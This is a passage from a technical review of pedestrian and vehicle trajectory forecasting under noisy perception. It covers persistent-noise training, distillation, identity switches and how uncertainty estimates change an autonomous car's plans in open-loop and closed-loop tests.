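### Errors that persist from step to step

For training, the team adds noise from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process to clean tracks. The error $n_t$ changes according to

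$$n_{t+1}=(1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh random value from a standard normal distribution. The main experiments use $\theta=0.15$. If one step counts as one unit of time, each error keeps 85% of the previous one and adds a random change. The team draws $\sigma$ separately for each pedestrian from the measured errors of a real tracker, so some training tracks are much noisier than others.

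Averaging reduces persistent errors less than independent ones. The average of eight independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, but this rises to 0.33 m if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.85. A forecaster trained on independent noise may therefore learn to rely too heavily on a smoothed track.

The team compared the two kinds of noise on Oxford Town Centre. Each cell gives minADE, then minFDE:

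| Noise in training | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 / 1.33 m | 1.56 / 1.76 m | 0.91 / 1.46 m |
| Independent | 0.60 / 0.94 m | 0.92 / 1.13 m | 0.70 / 1.15 m |
| Persistent | 0.58 / 0.89 m | 0.64 / 0.65 m | 0.60 / 1.02 m |

Independent noise alone accounted for most of the improvement in minADE, from about two thirds for SingularTrajectory to nine tenths for MART. Making the errors persist made a large further difference only for VISTA. The comparison measured accuracy but not coverage.

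The persistent noise may also have been stronger than the independent noise. *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data* (2026) gives the long-run variance of such a process as $\sigma^2/(2\theta)$, which means a standard deviation of about $1.8\sigma$ here. If the independent noise had a standard deviation of $\sigma$, larger errors could explain some of the difference. The paper's experiments avoid this problem by setting the size and duration of the noise separately.

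### A teacher trained on clean tracks

The full method also uses distillation. A teacher network trains on clean tracks and then stays fixed, while a student network receives a noisy version of the same history. The student's loss adds the NLL of the true future path under its forecast to the NLL of the teacher's mean path under that forecast. This trains the student to predict roughly what it would have predicted from a clean history. The car needs only the student.

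The student does not copy the teacher's covariance, because the teacher's predictions have fewer sources of error. If a pedestrian's choice of path contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 m in each direction and independent noise in the history contributes 0.8 m, the teacher should output 0.6 m and the student 1 m. If the student copied the teacher's 0.6 m, its 95% region would contain only 66% of the true positions.

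Leaving out the teacher's covariance only partly solves this problem. The distance between the student's mean and the teacher's mean depends on the noise but not on the pedestrian's free choice, so the second term on its own pushes the standard deviation towards 0.8 m. With equal weights for both terms, the best compromise in this example is 0.91 m, and the 95% region would contain 91% of the true positions. The measured results show no clear sign of this effect. Adding the teacher made the regions smaller in eight of nine combinations of forecaster and dataset, but coverage still rose in seven of those eight.

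On the VIRAT surveillance videos, a student that also copied the covariance had a minADE of 0.56 m for MART, 0.58 m for VISTA and 0.52 m for SingularTrajectory, almost the same as with persistent noise and no teacher. Copying only the mean gave 0.43 m, 0.52 m and 0.43 m. The published comparison does not include coverage, which copying the covariance should harm most.

### Five ways to prepare a forecaster

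The main experiment compares five set-ups. All of them use the covariance as an input and train with NLL:

1. The forecaster trains on clean tracks.
2. The same forecaster receives tracks smoothed by a Kalman filter.
3. The forecaster trains on the output of the tracker used in the test.
4. The forecaster trains on clean tracks with persistent noise.
5. The forecaster also learns from the clean teacher.

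On Oxford Town Centre, training used the first 80% of the video and testing the last 20%. The forecasters output 20 possible paths, each with its own covariance at every time step. The table gives minADE and the coverage of the 95% region:

| Set-up | SingularTrajectory | MART | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 0.91 m, 75% | 0.81 m, 83% | 1.57 m, 26% |
| Kalman filter | 0.76 m, 70% | 0.76 m, 75% | 0.69 m, 46% |
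| Tracker output | 0.72 m, 86% | 0.68 m, 95% | 0.91 m, 73% |
| Persistent noise | 0.60 m, 94% | 0.58 m, 97% | 0.64 m, 59% |
| Persistent noise and teacher | 0.54 m, 95% | 0.51 m, 98% | 0.56 m, 86% |

The full method had the lowest minADE for all three forecasters, as it did on VIRAT and the pedestrian dataset ETH/UCY. Persistent noise without a teacher also beat training on tracker output in all nine combinations. This is surprising because tracker output should resemble the test data most closely. The team warns that training on it can overfit to one tracker's faults, but the test used the same tracker. Another possible reason is that real tracker output contains identity switches, which pair one person's history with another person's future, while artificial noise does not.

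A separate test on Oxford Town Centre supports giving the covariance to the forecaster. With noisy training tracks, VISTA's minADE fell from 0.69 m when it only predicted a covariance to 0.64 m when it also received one as input. Ivanovic and colleagues had added a Bhattacharyya term to the loss because they doubted that the input alone would be enough. The new result shows that the input can improve accuracy with ordinary NLL training, although the forecaster might be using only the overall level of uncertainty, not its changes over time.

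### When filtering reduces coverage

For SingularTrajectory on Oxford Town Centre, the Kalman filter improved minADE from 0.91 m to 0.76 m but reduced coverage from 75% to 70%. The change from unfiltered to filtered tracks in all nine combinations was:

| Dataset and forecaster | minADE | Coverage of 95% region | Area of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, SingularTrajectory | 0.91 → 0.76 m | 75.0 → 70.0% | 5.6 → 3.4 m² |
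| Oxford, MART | 0.81 → 0.76 m | 83.3 → 75.1% | 10.8 → 4.7 m² |
| Oxford, VISTA | 1.57 → 0.69 m | 25.6 → 45.6% | 0.8 → 0.6 m² |
| VIRAT, SingularTrajectory | 0.90 → 0.72 m | 72.0 → 70.0% | 5.2 → 3.0 m² |
| VIRAT, MART | 1.09 → 0.79 m | 75.5 → 72.3% | 11.2 → 3.7 m² |
| VIRAT, VISTA | 0.76 → 0.58 m | 38.3 → 45.6% | 0.5 → 0.6 m² |
| ETH/UCY, SingularTrajectory | 0.64 → 0.55 m | 57.5 → 62.5% | 2.8 → 2.5 m² |
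| ETH/UCY, MART | 0.72 → 0.61 m | 62.5 → 66.5% | 8.6 → 3.9 m² |
| ETH/UCY, VISTA | 0.66 → 0.58 m | 47.5 → 52.5% | 0.8 → 0.8 m² |

Filtering made every forecaster more accurate, but it reduced coverage for SingularTrajectory and MART on both Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, four of the nine combinations of forecaster and dataset. In these four, the predicted regions shrank proportionally more than the errors. For MART on Oxford Town Centre, the ellipse's area fell by 57% (a 34% reduction in its radii), while minADE fell by only 6%.

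A filter removes rapid jitter more easily than slow drift, so a smoothed track can look clean but still be in the wrong place. A forecaster trained on clean tracks may then predict a narrow region. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. On ETH/UCY, MART's regions also shrank by more than half, yet coverage rose slightly.

Filtering improved NLL in all nine combinations, but it made the 95% region less trustworthy for a planner that relies on it. None of the five set-ups used both the filter and training on noisy tracks. Using both might have let the forecaster learn how much error remains after filtering.

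### Coverage gained by enlarging the region

For MART on VIRAT, the full method raised coverage from 75.5% to 98.5% compared with training on clean tracks, and reduced the area of the 95% region from 11.2 to 4.9 m². Since the regions shrank, the higher coverage came from better forecasts rather than from larger regions.

VISTA's coverage on Oxford Town Centre rose from 26% to 86%, but the area of its regions grew from 0.84 to 8.03 m², equivalent to increasing a circle's radius from 0.5 to 1.6 m. The original regions were clearly too small. But if VISTA's errors were normally distributed, enlarging the regions this much would have raised coverage to about 94% without any improvement in accuracy. The measured 86% suggests that some errors were much larger than a normal distribution would predict.

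The team's coverage measure may also favour large regions, because it calculates coverage for each of the 20 paths separately and then combines the results. If one path turns left and another goes straight, a pedestrian who turns left should be outside the straight path's region. A forecast can therefore have low coverage by this measure even if the 20 paths together describe the pedestrian's options well.

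### From fixed cameras to a moving car

Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT contain fixed surveillance camera footage of pedestrians. The team splits each video by time, so the training and test data show the same places and may include some of the same people. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar street.

A camera on a moving car introduces errors that a fixed camera does not have. If a camera 1.5 m above a flat road sees a pedestrian's feet 30 m away, an unnoticed tilt of 1° changes the estimated distance to 22 m or 46 m. The tilt affects the estimates for everyone in view, and it would not show up in the size of a bounding box or the detector's confidence. Lidar can reduce this error because it measures distance directly. *EgoTraj-Bench*, whose trajectory histories come from a moving camera, reports that current forecasters become much less accurate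 with this kind of noise.

The team also compared its method with a denoiser modelled on the one by Li and colleagues, whose code is not public. With SingularTrajectory on Oxford Town Centre, minADE was 0.65 m for the denoiser and 0.54 m for the full method. A reimplementation may perform worse than the original. The original denoiser's main tests were also easier, because they used independent noise. With noise of 0.4 m, simple wavelet smoothing reduced one forecaster's average error from 0.51 m to 0.44 m, and the denoiser reduced it to 0.40 m.

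Li and colleagues also tested naturally noisy tracks, which they identified as the 10% that deviated most from a smooth curve. The denoiser again gave the lowest error, 0.42 m compared with 0.48 m for the unfiltered tracks. But some of these tracks may be accurate records of people who changed direction abruptly.

Da Silva Martins's team does not address missed detections or completed identity switches. A completed switch is especially hard to represent with a covariance. While two people cross paths, both detections are plausible and the covariance is large. Once they separate, only one may be plausible, so the covariance shrinks again even though the track's history belongs to the other person.

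### Forecasting without trusting one association

Identity switches can greatly increase forecast error. *MTP* (Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) compared forecasts from true and tracked histories of the same objects. On nuScenes, minADE rose from 0.47 m to 8.35 m for vehicles with an identity switch, and from 0.62 m to 14.52 m for vehicles whose track broke or did not closely match the true path.

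One remedy is to keep up to 20 alternative sets of tracks. The system makes forecasts from each set, then groups similar forecasts and keeps one from each group. Unlike a single covariance, this preserves the alternatives as separate paths. With the same number of final forecasts, minADE fell from 8.35 m to 3.92 m for vehicles with identity switches, and from 2.32 m to 1.59 m across all vehicles.

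The 20 alternative sets of tracks do not always include a correct one. Of 7,083 identity switches on nuScenes, 2,835 appeared in all 20 sets. Using 20 sets also slowed tracking on the KITTI dataset from 207 to 8 frames a second.

*Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) uses forecasts to repair the tracks. It makes a forecast from each detection and links detections whose forecasts agree, instead of comparing only their current positions. Weng and colleagues tested this repair and their own method, which uses alternative tracks, separately and together on a set of pedestrian videos. The average error was 1.02 m with ordinary tracking, 0.89 m with the repair, 0.85 m with alternative tracks and 0.77 m with both.

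A forecaster can also work without finished tracks. In *Whose Track Is It Anyway?*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022) give it the detections and a matrix of similarity scores between detections in successive frames. This input contains all the information in the finished tracks, plus the matches a tracker would have rejected. They report that forecast errors fell by up to 57.9% overall and 88.6% in cases with tracking errors.

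The gains were smaller in *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). Its forecaster combines information from up to ten possible matches for each detection, weighted by plausibility. Most of the improvement on nuScenes came from realistic training data. Given tracked histories, a forecaster trained only on true ones had an error of 1.49 m after three seconds, and training on tracked histories as well reduced this to 1.19 m. Learning to match the detections reduced the error to 1.15 m, and using several matches and their uncertainty reduced it to 1.11 m.

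Zhang and colleagues also tested how much detail about the uncertainty the forecaster needs. Adding a single score for each match to the version with an error of 1.15 m lowered the error by less than 1%. A longer list of features, combined over time, lowered it by 2.7%. The single score evidently left out information that the forecaster could use.

*HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further for vehicles and removes all identities from the past positions in Argoverse 2. Its forecaster marks which parts of the road were occupied at each moment, then works backwards from a vehicle's current state to reconstruct its probable path. Its minFDE was 1.33 m, close to the forecaster QCNet's 1.29 m with perfect tracks. Without identities, QCNet's minFDE rose to 3.23 m, and retraining reduced it only to 1.49 m.

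Xu and colleagues propose their forecaster as a fallback for when tracking fails. After a failure, QCNet needed about 1.4 seconds of new tracked history to become more accurate than the fallback, and vehicles travelled an average of 10.7 m in that time. The test removed identities but did not add position noise, so it does not show how well the reconstruction works when the detections are inaccurate.

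## What uncertainty estimates change in the vehicle's plan

Better forecasts and uncertainty estimates make driving safer only if they change what the planner does. Suppose an object on the road ahead is either an empty bag or a rock, and the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to hitting a rock, 0 to hitting a bag, and 5 to steering around the object. It should steer around the object whenever the probability of a rock is above 5%. If the true probability is 10%, an estimate of 40% is badly calibrated but leads to the same path as the correct estimate. With an estimate of 1%, the planner would drive straight on, for an expected penalty of 10 instead of 5.

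### Measuring robustness from the input to the plan

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, judge an uncertainty estimate by its effect on the whole system. Their robustness measure works as follows:

1. Add a disturbance $\epsilon$ to the input of every scene in a dataset.
2. Run the system on these scenes and average the cost of the resulting plans.
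3. Repeat this for other disturbances, and fit a Gaussian process, which estimates the cost between the tested points and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. Find the share of the tested range in which the average cost is below a limit $c$ with a probability of at least 90%.

The set of acceptable disturbances is

$$S=\{\epsilon : \mathbb{E}_x[C(f(p_\epsilon(x)))]<c\},$$

where $p_\epsilon(x)$ is the disturbed input, $f$ the system and $C$ the cost. A larger set means a more robust system.

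They applied this to a system that forecasts the nearest road user's path with Trajectron++ and then plans the car's own path, using 12,452 samples from nuScenes. The disturbance changed the last step of the road user's history by up to 5 m/s² in acceleration and up to $\pi$ in steering rate. They extracted two uncertainty scores from the forecast, each scaled from 0 to 1. The *spread score* is the entropy of the most likely normal distribution, and the *path-choice score* is the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the possible paths.

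Two planners use these scores. The avoidance planner gives more weight to the collision cost as uncertainty rises, which keeps the vehicle further from the other road user. The lane-keeping planner is meant to rely less on the forecast and keep the vehicle near the centre of its lane. The baseline planner uses the forecast paths and their probabilities, but neither score.

In the table, the overall cost combines collision risk, progress towards the goal, lane position and control effort. The lost distance is how much closer the car came to other road users. Both are measured relative to a system that knows the nearest road user's true future, so a negative value means the car did better than that system.

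| Uncertainty score and planner | Overall cost (×100) | Acceptable disturbances, overall cost | Lost distance | Acceptable disturbances, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.44 | 9.2% | 0.5 cm | 3.6% |
| Spread, avoidance | −0.76 | 0% | 0.4 cm | 3.6% |
| Path choice, avoidance | 2.90 | 8.4% | −2.6 cm | 7.3% |
| Spread, lane keeping | −0.49 | 100% | 7.8 cm | 0% |
| Path choice, lane keeping | −0.19 | 100% | 8.3 cm | 0% |

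The results depend on which score is paired with which planner. With the avoidance planner, the spread score improved overall driving but hardly changed the distance, while the path-choice score increased the distance but made overall driving worse. No combination beat the baseline in all four columns, and the average differences in distance are only a few centimetres.

Some of the set sizes may not reflect sensitivity to noise. The lane-keeping planner exceeded the 2 cm limit for lost distance even without any disturbance, so its 0% doesn't show that it is sensitive to noise. Its 100% for overall cost may come partly from relying less on the forecast, since noise cannot affect a planner that ignores other vehicles. The avoidance planner with the spread score got 0% although its undisturbed cost was far below the limit. Perhaps its cost rose sharply with any disturbance, or the 35 tested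 disturbances were too few for the Gaussian process to reach 90% certainty.

### When an accurate uncertainty value makes a plan worse

In a separate test, Deglurkar and colleagues kept the forecasts fixed and gave the planner every uncertainty value from 0 to 1 in turn. The lane-keeping planner drove best at about 0.5.

Its cost formula explains why. For an uncertainty of $\sigma$, the planner multiplies the collision and goal terms by $\sigma$ and the lane and control terms by $1/(1-\sigma)$. The weight of avoiding a collision relative to staying in lane is therefore proportional to

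$$\frac{\sigma}{1/(1-\sigma)}=\sigma(1-\sigma),$$

which is 0.25 at $\sigma=0.5$, 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and zero at 0. If the forecaster correctly reports that it is certain, this planner ignores the other vehicle. An estimator stuck at 0.5 would serve it better than an accurate one. The fault lies in the planner, but no calibration test of the forecaster would reveal it.

The same paper includes a system that helps aircraft pilots detect vehicles on a runway. One tracker used each of the detector's confidence values directly, and poor calibration harmed it far more than it harmed two trackers that used the mean and variance of recent values. Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that a well-designed later stage can make up for an unreliable estimate.

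However, using confidence did not generally make the runway system more robust to changes in image brightness. A tracker that did not use confidence kept its rate of missed objects acceptable over 93% of the tested brightness range, compared with 22% to 82% for the trackers that did. Its false alarm rate was also the most robust, but its position accuracy was the least robust.

### Better forecasts, nearly the same plans

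*On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper from the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute, compares two forecasters, Trajectron++ and HAICU, each paired with the same planner. HAICU has the same basic design as Trajectron++ but also receives the detector's class probabilities, for example 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian. (The forecaster in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* received position covariances instead.) The planner repeatedly optimises a short sequence of movements while limiting the probability of a collision.

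On a dataset of real drives that includes class probabilities, HAICU's forecasts were clearly better, but the plans were almost identical:

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU |
|---|---|---|
| minADE of the forecasts | 1.11 m | 0.96 m |
| NLL of the forecasts | −2.30 | −2.96 |
| Average distance of the plan from the human driver's path | 0.454 m | 0.449 m |
| Difference in path length from the human driver's | 0.667 m | 0.537 m |
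| Closest distance to another vehicle | 8.46 m | 8.48 m |

Andrei Ivanovic and colleagues give several reasons. Both forecasters were accurate over the first steps, which matter most to a planner that soon replans. In the scenes they inspected, the large errors involved vehicles that posed no danger to the car. Both versions also had the same goal, the human driver's final position, and the planner prioritized staying near a reference path towards it. Finally, the test was open-loop, meaning it moved the car back to its recorded position after every step, so a poor decision could not make later situations worse.

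They suggest that planners can be made robust to poor calibration. Their test supports this only weakly, because few scenes gave the planner a reason to act differently. They also did not measure calibration directly, and a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) can come from more accurate predicted positions as well as from better uncertainty estimates.

### The same forecasters in closed loop

In the 2026 follow-up, Shah and colleagues used the nuPlan simulator in closed loop. The car drives along its own planned path, and the other vehicles react to it. They also added a forecaster that assumes constant velocity and a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 m. With forecasts of eight seconds, the results were:

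| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| NLL | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Progress relative to the human driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

This time the choice of forecaster made a large difference. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ in the driving score is about three times its standard error. Its lead over the constant-velocity forecaster is much less certain. The differences with three-second forecasts are all much less certain too, with scores of 0.64, 0.72 and 0.70.

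Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to better calibration and conclude that negative log-likelihood (NLL) and entropy predict driving performance better than positional accuracy does. Their figures only partly support this. The calibration errors are almost equal, and the vehicle drove better with the constant-velocity forecaster than with Trajectron++, even though the constant-velocity forecaster's NLL was several hundred times as high.

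The new result does not show that class uncertainty helps in closed loop either. nuPlan provides no class probabilities, so HAICU lacked the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++, though training with class probabilities may still have helped it. The planner and the dataset had also changed since 2024, so closed-loop testing may not be the only cause of the larger effect.

The size of the forecast regions probably helps explain why the car made so little progress. The planner keeps the car outside an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability, enlarged to allow for the size of both vehicles. HAICU's average entropy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 m, and Trajectron++'s to about 2.4 m. If the chosen probability is 95%, the margin is 2.3 m for HAICU and 5.9 m for Trajectron++, which is wider than a typical lane.

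Width cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Shah and colleagues doubled HAICU's covariances, it still scored 0.71, while Trajectron++ scored only 0.58 with its covariances cut to a quarter. If this test also used eight-second forecasts, as its results suggest, the scaled standard deviations were about 1.3 m for HAICU and 1.2 m for Trajectron++. In an example scene, Trajectron++ did not predict that a nearby vehicle might turn right, so the planner avoided the wrong area.

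HAICU scored highest, at 0.77, when its covariances were reduced to a third. It scored 0.73 with the original covariances and 0.64 with covariances five times as large. Shah and colleagues infer that its forecasts overstate the uncertainty. But the planner's rule is also more cautious than they describe. They call the avoided region the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability of no collision, but for a 95% ellipse, the probability of a collision at the region's edge is at most 0.7%, because the other vehicle would have to be beyond the ellipse on that side. Halving a correct covariance would raise this limit to 4.2%, close to the intended 5%. The planner could therefore drive better with understated covariances even if the original ones were perfectly calibrated.

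### Why added Gaussian noise is a poor test of a planner

Neither of these studies disturbed the forecaster's input. To test a planner with realistic errors, researchers can use a *perception error model*, which turns a list of the true objects in a scene into a list that a real detector might have produced. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, compared several such models. They gave a planner simulated detections and forecasts, then measured how far its path was from the one it chose with real ones:

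| Source of the errors | Difference in path after 3 s | Real collision scenes reproduced | Overlap of simulated and real collision scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 cm | 58% | 53% |
| Gaussian noise | 15.9 cm | 93% | 35% |
| Mixture fitted to real errors | 18.0 cm | 94% | 25% |
| Learned, each object separately | 7.0 cm | 64% | 58% |
| Learned, whole scene | 5.6 cm | 74% | 65% |

Gaussian noise was less realistic than no noise. It reproduced most of the real collision scenes, but judging by the figures, about 64% of its simulated collisions did not occur with real perception, compared with 16% for the model of the whole scene. A mixture of normal distributions fitted to the real errors did no better, so using the wrong amount of noise was not the only problem.

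Real detection errors depend on the scene. A detector is more likely to miss a pedestrian who is partly hidden. A camera-based detector may report one vehicle twice at different distances, or give a whole row of parked cars the wrong orientation. Adding independent noise to each true object cannot produce a duplicate, and it gives several objects the same error only by chance.

### Searching for small errors that cause a collision

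In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to learn the patterns in a detector's errors. The model takes the true objects and the map as input and predicts a normal distribution over a set of hidden variables. A decoder turns a sample of these variables into a list of detections. Extra inputs that correspond to no real object let the model add false detections. The team trained a separate version on the output of each of three camera-based detectors.

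For the detector DETR3D, the difference between modeled and real average position errors, measured across detection thresholds, was 0.48 with fixed Gaussian noise, 0.12 with the best model that treated objects separately and 0.05 with EMPERROR. For orientation, EMPERROR was no better than the best of the simpler models.

They then searched for errors that would make a planner fail. The search starts at the mean of the hidden variables and changes them step by step to bring the planned path closer to another object. Each variable must stay within $\kappa$ standard deviations of its mean, and a penalty discourages unlikely values. The planner had learned to imitate human drivers, using the same detector's output as its input, so it was used to ordinary detection errors. The share of nuScenes scenes in which its three-second plan led to a collision was:

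| Detector | Real detections | EMPERROR, no search | $\kappa=1$ | $\kappa=2$ | $\kappa=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

Hanselmann and colleagues report the largest increase, 85% (from 3.36% to 6.20%). In the examples they show, the false detections made the planner accelerate without reason or brake suddenly.

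These percentages give the share of scenes in which the search found at least one harmful set of errors. They are not the probability of a collision on the road, because those errors might occur very rarely. Hanselmann and colleagues checked that the harmful errors were no larger than DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, but a combination of ordinary-sized errors can still be very unlikely.

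The planner received bounding boxes without position uncertainty, so the experiment does not show whether a good uncertainty estimate would have prevented the collisions. Running the same search against a planner that receives covariances would test this. A duplicate vehicle would still be difficult to handle, because a covariance describes uncertainty about an object's position, not about whether the object exists.

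### When calibration matters to the plan

Calibration still matters. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* tests its effect on a simulated robot that moves through recorded pedestrian crowds. The paper trains each of four forecasters with the usual loss and again with a loss that rewards calibration, then compares the two versions in four places. The second loss reduced calibration error in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Of those 15, the robot reached its goal more often in ten, equally often in one and less often in four. Three of the four declines came with the three smallest improvements in calibration.

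In one comparison, the robot succeeded in 91% of runs with a calibrated forecaster and 80% with the alternative, even though the calibrated forecaster's average position error was higher (3.25 m versus 1.14 m). The robot's path was also 30% longer and took about twice as long. There were only 44 test runs, so the gain in success rate amounts to about five runs. Still, choosing by accuracy alone would have favored the forecaster that led to more collisions.

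Calibration scores average over all objects, but a planner needs good estimates mainly for the few that could change its path. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the plan would improve if the car could resolve an uncertainty. The system generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each and calculates the expected reduction in cost from knowing which version is true. In the example of the bag and the rock, with a 10% probability of a rock, knowing which it is would reduce the expected cost from 5 to 0.5. If the object were on the pavement, the uncertainty would be the same but the gain would be zero.

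The car requests help from a large vision model in the cloud only when the expected gain is high enough. In the CARLA simulator, this halved unnecessary requests compared with requesting help at fixed intervals, and raised the success rate by more than 6%. But the calculation needs realistic probabilities. If the car put the probability of a rock at 1%, it would estimate the gain at 0.95 instead of 4.5 and might not request help.

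### What open-loop tests can hide

The plans in the 2024 workshop paper, the nuScenes study and the EMPERROR experiment were all tested in open loop, which can hide the benefit of a better uncertainty estimate. A car that slows down early because a cyclist's position is uncertain has more time to react later, but an open-loop test resets the car after each step, so it doesn't measure that extra time.

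Open-loop test scores can also predict driving performance poorly. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the same planners' published results in open-loop and closed-loop tests. For seven planners, distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although their table gives −0.14. An open-loop score that includes collisions, staying on the road and progress had a much stronger correlation, 0.90 for eight planners.

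Even that score favoured a cautious planner, SafeDrive, which had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. SafeDrive ranked third of eight in open loop but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower closed-loop rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because they describe the closed-loop rules as counting speed separately. If excessive caution did cause the drop, open-loop tests could also hide the harm done by overstated uncertainty.

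*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining an open-loop test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other road users react. For perception errors, the closed-loop test should reproduce how long each error lasts. The planner can correct its path almost at once if a false vehicle disappears after a tenth of a second, so an open-loop test may exaggerate the danger. If the false vehicle remains for two seconds, the car may brake hard in front of traffic, and an open-loop test would not show how the driver behind reacts.
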